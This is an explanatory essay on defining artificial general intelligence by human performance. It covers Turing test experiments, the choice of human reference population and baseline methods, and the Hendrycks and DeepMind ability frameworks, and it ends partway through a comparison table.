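# Defining Artificial General Intelligence by Human Performance

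## Why is artificial general intelligence defined by comparison with people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad ability, rather than skill at one kind of task. Most definitions also set how capable the system must be, usually by comparing it with a human. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that reviews nine earlier definitions, sums up the common usage as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Whether a system counts as AGI depends heavily on how one reads that phrase. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or nearly, with its new model Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) replied that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, and that by others AI systems still lacked essential abilities.

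The word "general" is there because machines were for a long time limited to narrow tasks. A pocket calculator multiplies faster and more accurately than any person but can do almost nothing else. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, wrote that most people of his day saw each machine as serving a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one. Programs that beat people at chess and Go later fitted the same description. The 1990s were a low point for the field, and Ben Goertzel, who still wanted to build a machine with wide-ranging intelligence, told Musser that if you talked about real thinking machines then, people "thought you were a nutcase". Researchers like him needed a name that set their aim apart from work on single-purpose programs.

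### From the imitation game to the term

Machines were being compared with people before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman answer typed questions out of sight, and an interrogator tries to work out which is which while the man tries to mislead. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The machine was therefore measured against how well a man passes for a woman. In the simpler version that is usual today, a person and a machine both try to seem human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

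Turing also saw a weakness in the game. A man who tried to pass for a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one", and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play the game well. The game could therefore provide evidence that a machine thinks, but little evidence that it does not.

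The phrase "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about future arms races. Gubrud used it for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. They had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. The comparison with people needs no further defence in that setting, because the machines would be replacing people.

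Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, arrived at the same phrase in 2001 without knowing Gubrud's paper. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, he suggested it for a book that Goertzel was preparing. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book under that title in 2007. The definition quoted from it covers systems that have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them at their creation. It does not mention people. Morris and colleagues credit Legg and Goertzel with another wording, which defines AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point," and he and his colleagues fully expected machines to pass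 it.

### A machine passes Turing's test

Language models have since met Turing's own standard. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used a simplified version of his test, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is human. Interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time. This version is lenient because an interrogator can call every witness human. Jones and Bergen ran the three-party game in 2025 and published it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

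They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays participants to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator had a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, chatted with both for up to five minutes, and then had to pick the human. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the interrogators were paying attention. Over 1,023 games, they picked the machine at these rates:

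| Machine witness | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 won nearly three in four games when its prompt included a persona, but only about one in three without it. Every language model received a prompt with instructions to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human, along with useful background such as recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to act like a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later run with fifteen-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the same persona won 59% of its games, and ELIZA won 17%.

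Whether a machine "passed" depends partly on the threshold. Turing's forecast of 70% correct identifications means that the machine wins at least 30% of the time, which GPT-4.5 did without a persona. ELIZA fell only seven percentage points short, which suggests that this threshold is too low to mean much. Jones and Bergen used 50%, the rate expected if interrogators guessed at random, and GPT-4.5 with the persona easily exceeded it in both groups.

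The argument about machine intelligence continued anyway, and the transcripts help to explain why. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation when explaining their verdicts. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human, so a model has to leave much of its knowledge out of its answers to win. Turing had expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in one of his sample exchanges the witness takes thirty seconds over a sum and gets it wrong by 100. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), Benjamin Bergen concluded that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

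The result seems to be more than a trick, at least in conversation. Jones and Bergen point out that in the three-party game a machine has to seem more human than an actual person about half the time, which slang and typing errors alone could not achieve. But the evidence covers at most fifteen minutes of chat, and even people who believe that AGI has arrived do not base their case on it. Four other scholars at UC San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already qualify as AGI. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they treat the Turing test as the lowest of three tiers of evidence, below expert performance and revolutionary scientific discovery.

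The experiment also shows why "human-like" and "human-level" need to be distinguished. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) uses "human-like" for a system that thinks in the way people do and "human-level" for one that thinks as well as people do, by whatever means. Neither implies the other, since a system could match people at mathematics by methods no person uses, and a faithful model of human thought could be bad at mathematics. Turing's game tests neither directly, because a witness wins by seeming human to someone who sees only the text. Most definitions of AGI are about human-level intelligence.

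### Why keep people as the measure?

If seeming human is the wrong target, one could try leaving people out of the definition, as the 2007 book did. One reason to keep them is that human beings are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. Chen and his co-authors rely heavily on this, arguing that if individual humans have general intelligence, so do current language models. But a single example does not show which of its features are essential, so anyone using it must decide which to leave out. Chen's group does not require a body, citing Stephen Hawking, and does not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either. Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human thinking do not matter for machines, and that machines have cognitive processes people lack.

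People also decide which tasks are worth doing. Morris and colleagues want to test AI on real tasks that people value, including artistic and social ones as well as paid work. This is a good reason to choose tasks according to human interests, but a much weaker reason to use a human score as the pass mark, because people don't buy a tool such as a calculator for being as good as a person.

Comparing AI with people is appealing partly because researchers can build on decades of work by psychologists, who have designed tests of memory, reasoning and other abilities and recorded how people do on them. Still, Burnell and colleagues, who favour this approach, do not think the benchmarks now available for AI are good enough. They find large gaps in the coverage of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the better tests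 are public, so a model may have been trained on the answers. The tests may also lack construct validity, meaning that they may not measure the abilities they are named after, even if they do so in people.

The remaining argument is that human level is worth defining as a warning of large social effects. Morris and colleagues expect that systems around human level across most cognitive tasks may bring rapid social change, partly because they could substitute for labour. But human level is at best a rough marker of when those effects would come. Gubrud argued that a machine that merely reproduced human reasoning would probably surpass people at once, since it would not tire, could draw directly on databases and could be copied without twenty years of schooling. He expected AI to develop unevenly and bypass human equivalence altogether, so large effects could come before any system matches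 people across the full range of tasks. They could also come well after, because, as Morris and colleagues note, law or custom can keep a capable system out of use.

### What a comparison consists of

Most definitions combine performance, which is how well a system does a given task, with generality, which is the range of tasks it can do. A calculator has superhuman performance and almost no generality. The first large language models, which Musser calls "barely articulate", had broad generality but poor performance. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that generality was the key property and that AGI had therefore arrived. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, is not yet good enough to qualify. The two sides could agree on what the models of 2023 did and still disagree on whether to call them AGI, because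 they had different views of how much performance the term requires.

A definition can set a quantitative or a qualitative threshold. A quantitative threshold is a score or rank that the system must reach. For example, Morris and colleagues set their "Competent" level at the median of skilled adults. A qualitative threshold is a property that the system must have whatever its scores, such as the ability to learn to solve new problems, a requirement in the 2007 book. Subasioglu and Subasioglu go further and propose requirements for how a system is organised internally, for instance that it can revise a single body of knowledge without retraining.

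Quantitative thresholds usually depend on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline, which is how a sample of people scored on the same tasks. The system's percentile is the share of that sample it outscores. For example, an AI system might solve 38 of the 50 logic puzzles in a benchmark. If 140 of 200 members of the public solve fewer, the system is at the 70th percentile. If only 50 of 200 engineers solve fewer, the same score puts the system at the 25th percentile.

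The engineers show that "as good as a human" doesn't specify which human. Morris and colleagues raise that question about Legg and Goertzel's wording, and also ask which tasks it covers, since people can do anything from making five minutes of small talk to running a mine. The phrase also doesn't set a pass mark. ELIZA came close to the one implied by Turing's forecast but fell far short of the one Jones and Bergen used. The conditions of the comparison can matter as much as the choice of model. A few lines of instruction doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, and a calculator or a longer time limit could have a similar effect on another test. Burnell and colleagues therefore want people and machines to have the same instructions, answer format and tools.

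People who agree on all four of these could still disagree about whether a system's inner workings matter. Morris and colleagues would judge a system only by what it can do, while Subasioglu and Subasioglu hold that its inner workings count too. The two groups could therefore accept the same scores for the same machine and disagree about whether it is AGI.

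## Which human should be the standard?

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on the reference population, the group of people whose results serve as the comparison. The populations in use range from people with no relevant skill to all of humanity taken together.

### One score, two percentiles

Suppose 1,000 adults take a reading test in a language that only 100 of them can read. An AI system outscores 40 of the 100 readers and all 900 of the others. This puts it at the 40th percentile among adults who can read the language and, because it beats 940 of the 1,000, at the 94th percentile among all adults. Morris and colleagues require the 50th percentile for their "Competent" level and the 90th for their "Expert" level, so the system would qualify as Expert when compared with all adults but fall short of Competent when compared only with those who can read the language.

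The size of the gap depends on how rare the skill is. If a share *s* of adults have the skill, and the system beats a share *p* of them as well as everyone who lacks it, then it beats (1 − *s*) + *s* × *p* of all adults. In the example, that is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. If only one adult in a hundred had the skill, a system could be worse than all of them and still be at the 99th percentile of all adults. For a skill nearly everyone has, such as recognising a face, the two percentiles are almost the same.

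A real case of this arose with GPT-4 and the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score of 298 out of 400 at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, could find no source for that figure in the report, but a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois gives nearly the same result. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, there were 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers. They also score lower, with a median of about 264 in February against 282 in July. Martínez compared GPT-4's score with other groups and got these percentiles:

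| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | – | – |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores are normally distributed, and Martínez gives both the 45th and the 48th percentile for the comparison with candidates who passed. He also had doubts about how the essays were graded. But GPT-4's score is the same in every row, and its rank falls from the top tenth to slightly below the median only because the comparison group changes.

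### The populations in use

Morris and colleagues change the reference population partway up their scale. At their lowest level of AI, "Emerging", a system must match or somewhat outperform an unskilled person. From "Competent" upwards, they count only adults with the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults literate and fluent in the language. At the top level, the system must outperform everyone.

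The unskilled standard is very easy to meet for skills that most people have never learned. Skilled adults are a better comparison if you want to know whether AI could do a translator's job, because the job requires knowing the language. But then somebody has to decide who counts as skilled. Lawyers can be identified by their licences, but there is no licence for giving good advice, and it isn't obvious whether two years of school French should count. Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule of comparing AI with skilled adults. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert, which should mean the 90th percentile of skilled adults, because its images are better than most people can draw, even though most people are not skilled at drawing.

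Using skilled adults also means that the comparison group changes with each task. A system at the median for law, programming and translation is as good as a typical lawyer, programmer and translator. Hardly anyone is all three, so the "median skilled adult" standard is modest on each task but would take an extraordinary person to meet overall.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as its standard throughout. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as that adult's, and it explicitly rejects an aggregate of everything that well-educated people know and can do. This keeps specialist professional knowledge out of the requirement. However, the standard is higher than "well-educated" suggests, because a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, rather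 than someone with a college degree. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in Greek sculpture, and I suspect many graduates would miss at least one of them.

No one knows how many adults would reach 100%, and Burnell and colleagues object that existing benchmarks of this sort lack robust comparisons with human performance. People can also use Hendrycks and colleagues' reference population without applying their test. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined one such claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He found that, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach.

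Burnell and colleagues would test a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. They want a broad sample, but they limit it to educated adults because they also want to know how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire through schooling and in adulthood. Testing such a sample produces a distribution of scores, so a system's percentile has a clear meaning. However, the sample excludes adults with less schooling and would contain few specialists. A sample of 1,000 adults might include only a handful of doctors, too few to show how a system compares with doctors. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability, and they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile on everything.

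*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes everyone alive as the reference population. It criticizes AI researchers' tendency to test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or online workers. Nobody can test a random sample of humanity, so the paper uses language models to estimate how such a sample would perform. A model receives a test question, the share of a known group that answered it correctly, and descriptions of that group and of the world population. It then estimates the share of all people who would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, forgetting, illness and language.

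They checked the method by having models predict a whole sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. It worked well on ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, where the best model was off by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the subgroups' own scores. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, the errors were 12 to 16 points. The models' estimates there correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup scores, so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse. Errors also grew with cultural distance, which is a serious problem for a method meant to cover the world. None of the checks used a real sample of the world's population.

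Even a perfect estimate of the world average would be a poor standard for some purposes. Most people never learned most of chemistry or have forgotten it, so a system could be far above average in the subject and still be useless to a chemist.

At the other extreme, some definitions require a system to match the best humans. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg uses "minimal AGI" for a system that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" for one that covers the entire range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. The website Keep the Future Human similarly reserves "full AGI" for systems that can do all the cognitive tasks that the most capable people do, without help or oversight.

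The forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that people often adopt this standard by accident. "Anything a human can do" includes what Einstein could do, though it sounds like ordinary ability, and probably no single person is world-class at everything. One commenter replied that exceptional people do all the interesting things humanity does, and that discussions of AGI's dangers were always about machines as capable as those people. Another suggested using the median person after a month of training, noting that most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, yet we would expect an AGI to play a decent game.

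The training proposal is attractive because testers would first teach ordinary adults the language, so they would not have to choose between readers and non-readers in the language example. But a month of training is plenty for chess and far too little for medicine, so someone would have to choose a length for each skill.

Finally, one can pool people's results. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, by the research group Epoch AI, does this for a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams, which had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the leading system on the benchmark, beat the average team but not the combined score of all eight. Whether it met the human standard therefore depended on whether the teams' results were averaged or combined.

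### How a human baseline is made, and how it goes wrong

To make a human baseline, researchers recruit people, explain the task, give them the same questions as the AI system and score the answers. Every step can change the result. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) is a good example because it replaced a small baseline with a large one for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about coloured grids. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

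An earlier study had put human accuracy at 83.8%, using 40 of ARC's 400 training puzzles. LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on all 400 training puzzles and the 400 evaluation puzzles, with about ten to twelve people per puzzle:

| Result | Training puzzles | Evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average accuracy, up to three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
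| Puzzles that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The average human score on the training puzzles was nearly eight points below the earlier estimate. The evaluation puzzles were harder still, so comparing an AI system's score on them with the earlier estimate set the human standard about 20 points too high.

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They received $10, with a possible $1 bonus, and most had five puzzles to solve. About a quarter of those who started the evaluation puzzles dropped out. The average would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic, but the range is wide for a number that people might use as the pass mark. They also warn that the average only reflects how workers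 on that site typically do at that rate of pay. More money for correct answers, tighter time limits or a broader sample might have changed it.

The 98.8% in the last row is a pooled score, not any one person's: it counts a puzzle as solved if at least one of about ten people solved it. A pooled score rises with the number of people even if none of them gets better. If one person in ten can solve a puzzle, the chance that at least one of ten people solves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With fifty people it is over 99%. The pooled score is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, which is how LeGris and colleagues use it, but it would be unfair to hold a single run of an AI system to the same standard.

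*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how test conditions affect people's accuracy when they answer questions about images. Participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they wanted, and got the question either before the image or only afterwards. Among 100 people tested online, average accuracy was 66.9% in the hardest condition, with a brief glimpse and the question afterwards, and 81.0% in the easiest, with the question first and unlimited time. Of 20 AI models, 13 outscored people tested in the hardest condition, but only 6 outscored those tested in the easiest.

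An 80-millisecond limit is obviously harsh, but most benchmark papers don't give readers enough information to tell whether there was one. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this type and found that 52 had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one paper mentioned a time limit. The original studies may still have been careful, even if they didn't report these details. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, while Kang and colleagues' participants scored only 60.6% in the easiest condition. These participants could not zoom in, and some of the details may have been too small to see on their screens.

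The human baseline also depends on practice and tools. Bar exam candidates have usually studied for months, whereas the ARC participants had one practice puzzle and a short quiz on the instructions. Martínez points out that the bar exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for GPT-4, which was trained on a huge amount of text. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They would compare a self-driving car with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. This seems sensible, but if people can use AI tools, the baseline will rise as AI improves.

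These problems seem to be common. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different sets of questions, and results without uncertainty estimates. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, or to explain why they have no human baseline. Disclosure lets readers see which people the system outperformed, though it does not improve the sample.

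### Is "human" too vague a standard?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI because "human" is not a definite standard. People differ in ability, culture, education and access to tools. There is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into one score, and no fixed limit on resources such as time. He adds that even a fixed human baseline would not capture generality, because people are good at the tasks their surroundings have prepared them for and bad at others, such as large-scale arithmetic, that are trivial for machines.

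One can answer the first objection by stating which people were tested and under what conditions. For example, "GPT-4 outscores 62% of first-time candidates on the Uniform Bar Exam" may be wrong, but it is clear enough to check. Majumdar's own formal definition allows such a standard. It defines AGI relative to a stated family of tasks, the probability of each task, a scoring method and a resource budget, and it can count a task as a success when the score reaches a stated threshold. That threshold could be the median score of 1,000 adults who were given calculators and an hour for the same test. Majumdar, who calls human-level intelligence a "sociological comparison", could reply that this only compares a system with those 1,000 adults, but that comparison is often what people want. His second objection matters only to those who think AGI must be general in some absolute sense, and most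 definitions require only about the range of abilities that people have.

Researchers who state which people they compared a model with still need to justify that choice. On the bar exam, GPT-4 scored above the median for July candidates and for first-time candidates, but slightly below the median for candidates who passed. All three groups are well defined, but a client choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer should care most about the candidates who passed, because people who fail generally cannot practise. The right comparison group for general intelligence is much harder to identify. An economist interested in jobs has reason to choose trained workers, while a psychologist might prefer a broad sample of adults, and more careful testing would not show that either choice was wrong.

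## What do tests modelled on human psychology contain?

After choosing which people to compare an AI system with, researchers must choose which abilities to test. Two groups have taken their lists of abilities from psychology. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a test that gives a system a single score out of 100%. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that would give it ten separate percentiles. The two lists have a lot in common, but they differ on basic matters, such as whether hearing should make up a tenth of general intelligence.

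### Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory is based mainly on correlations between test results collected over about a century. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. People who know many words tend to know many facts, so scores on the first two tests might have a correlation of 0.7. Scores on the two spatial tests might be as closely related, but the correlation between vocabulary and mental rotation might be only 0.3.

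Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a small number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could produce such a pattern. Here it would find one factor behind the verbal tests and another behind the spatial ones. Since 0.3 is well above zero, it could also find a general factor that affects all four.

CHC theory has the same structure on a much larger scale. It groups dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction (working out a rule from examples) and spatial scanning, into broad abilities, such as reasoning and visual processing, and places general intelligence at the top. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, and report that by the 2000s almost all the major clinical intelligence tests followed it, explicitly or implicitly. Their co-author Kevin McGrew is one of the theory's main developers, so their assessment is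 not neutral, but the theory has certainly shaped how psychologists build tests.

Psychologists disagree about the upper levels of the map. Carroll accepted the general factor, but Horn rejected it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2019 critique by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, among other works, on the theory's limitations. Canivez and other critics argue that the general factor accounts for most of what intelligence tests reliably measure, so a separate score for an ability such as visual processing adds little information beyond a person's overall score. Defenders reply that the general factor may be only a statistical summary, and that broad abilities help predict particular skills such as reading.

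If the critics are right, ten separate scores are largely redundant for people but not for AI models, which can be excellent at mathematics and unable to hear. The criticism therefore barely weakens the case for testing AI on many abilities, but it makes it harder to claim that psychology has established these ten as the right ones.

Factor analysis would also miss an ability that every adult had to the same degree, however important it was, because the method works from differences between people. This matters more for machines than for people, since a list made this way could leave out something that people take for granted and machines lack.

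### Ten abilities at ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues turned ten of the broad abilities into a test. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Some of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
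| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from earlier sessions | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not making up facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, producing and reasoning about images | 0% | 4% |
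| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, speaking naturally, rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading, arithmetic, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The test is a list of tasks with examples of each, rather than a fixed set of questions. A person decides whether the system can do each task, using the best evaluations available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues sometimes name a benchmark, but they usually treat a good score on it as necessary rather than sufficient. They expect this approach to last longer than a fixed benchmark, because automatic tests usually fail to cover everything they are meant to measure, and graders can switch to better tests as they appear. Companies sometimes train their models on questions very like those in a known test, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar ones.

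The drawback is that two graders can give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. Speech recognition alone is worth four points, and GPT-5 received all of them, so a stricter grader could have lowered its total noticeably.

The ten abilities have equal weights, but the tasks within them do not. For example, a natural, responsive voice is worth three points and planning is worth one. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total, because a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory.

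### Why both models scored zero for memory

One sample question for long-term memory storage is "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?" Others ask for a shopping list, the ending of the user's draft novel from the day before, or a balance sheet in a format agreed earlier in the week. A personal assistant would find most of these easy. To answer them, a model has to retain information between sessions, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 did not learn from their conversations. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe such models as "frozen" after training and say they reset with every new session. Adam Khoja is also a co-author of the definition.

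A model can appear to remember if the software around it feeds in old conversations or looks up stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these workarounds that hide the model's weak memory. They argue that long inputs take a lot of computation and become unworkable when a task requires weeks of accumulated context, and that looking up facts in a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

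GPT-5 lost its other points mostly on images, sound and made-up facts. Khoja and Hiscott report that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-4o and an average of 88.9% for people. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of obscure facts without internet access, it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions. It therefore earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, although it could recall ideas quickly.

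Some of the points lost for reasoning, including induction, may have been due to poor vision. Raven's Progressive Matrices is an intelligence test in which people choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Khoja and Hiscott found that the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and did better than most people, when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images.

Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could probably close every gap except long-term memory, which would need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He has since said that newer models have made him more confident in this forecast.

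### Later models

The scores for GPT-5 are more than a year old, and in August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory, if it ran in an agentic harness (software that gives a model tools and lets it work through long tasks). Todd doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability, and guessed that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities would be hard to test.

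Other tests suggest that at least the reasoning score is out of date. In 2025 Khoja and Hiscott listed the ARC puzzles among the tasks on which models were still below human level. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) covers ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series, in which the player explores an unfamiliar environment and has to work out its goal and rules. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This result can't be converted into points on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test abilities such as hearing or remembering last week's conversation. AGI Society also points out that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions that researchers have proposed.

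### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues draw on a wider range of research than test correlations, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking. They list eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech and actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
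- **Learning:** gaining knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, holding back impulses and switching between ways of thinking.

They add two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, each of which requires several basic faculties at once. Social cognition means interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

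The protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a specific ability. The questions should be private, and an independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks. Finally, the testers calculate the system's percentile on each faculty. A system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for attention, and the profile would show both figures instead of averaging them.

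Burnell and colleagues also want an estimate of uncertainty for each score, partly because a model can give very different answers when it repeats a task. They think a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, while one below the median on any of them would probably struggle in some. They do not say which profile would make a system AGI, only that a system that falls behind people on even one faculty lacks the generality of human intelligence. It is less clear how much such a weakness would matter in practice, and they call for more research on how each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

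The paper illustrates its method with three hypothetical systems and a hypothetical human sample. It reports no results for real systems, so it has no equivalent of GPT-5's 57% score.

DeepMind launched a competition with Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests. Burnell and colleagues asked the public to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties for which they thought existing tests were weakest. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April and could try their tests on a range of leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every category and $25,000 for each of the four best overall. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes entering two tests with a partner and winning a prize for the one on executive functions.

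Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, describes another entry in that category, a test in which models schedule employees' shifts. A program generates problems with 105 to 3,360 slots to fill, and standard optimisation software finds the best possible schedule for each. The model's score, from 0 to 100, depends on how its schedule compares with the best one. The average score across all models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. The best model overall, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 100 on small problems but 53.8 on large ones.

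The shift test meets some of DeepMind's requirements well. It can produce new problems indefinitely, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and it shows how performance declines as the problems grow. But Lothian compares the models with a perfect schedule, not with people. Someone trying to fill 3,360 slots by hand might do much worse than Gemini, so 53.8 could be a superhuman score. Researchers can use the test to rank models, but they would need human results to place any of them in a DeepMind profile.

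### How the two lists differ

Some abilities that get a full tenth of the score on one list are only part of a category on the other:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
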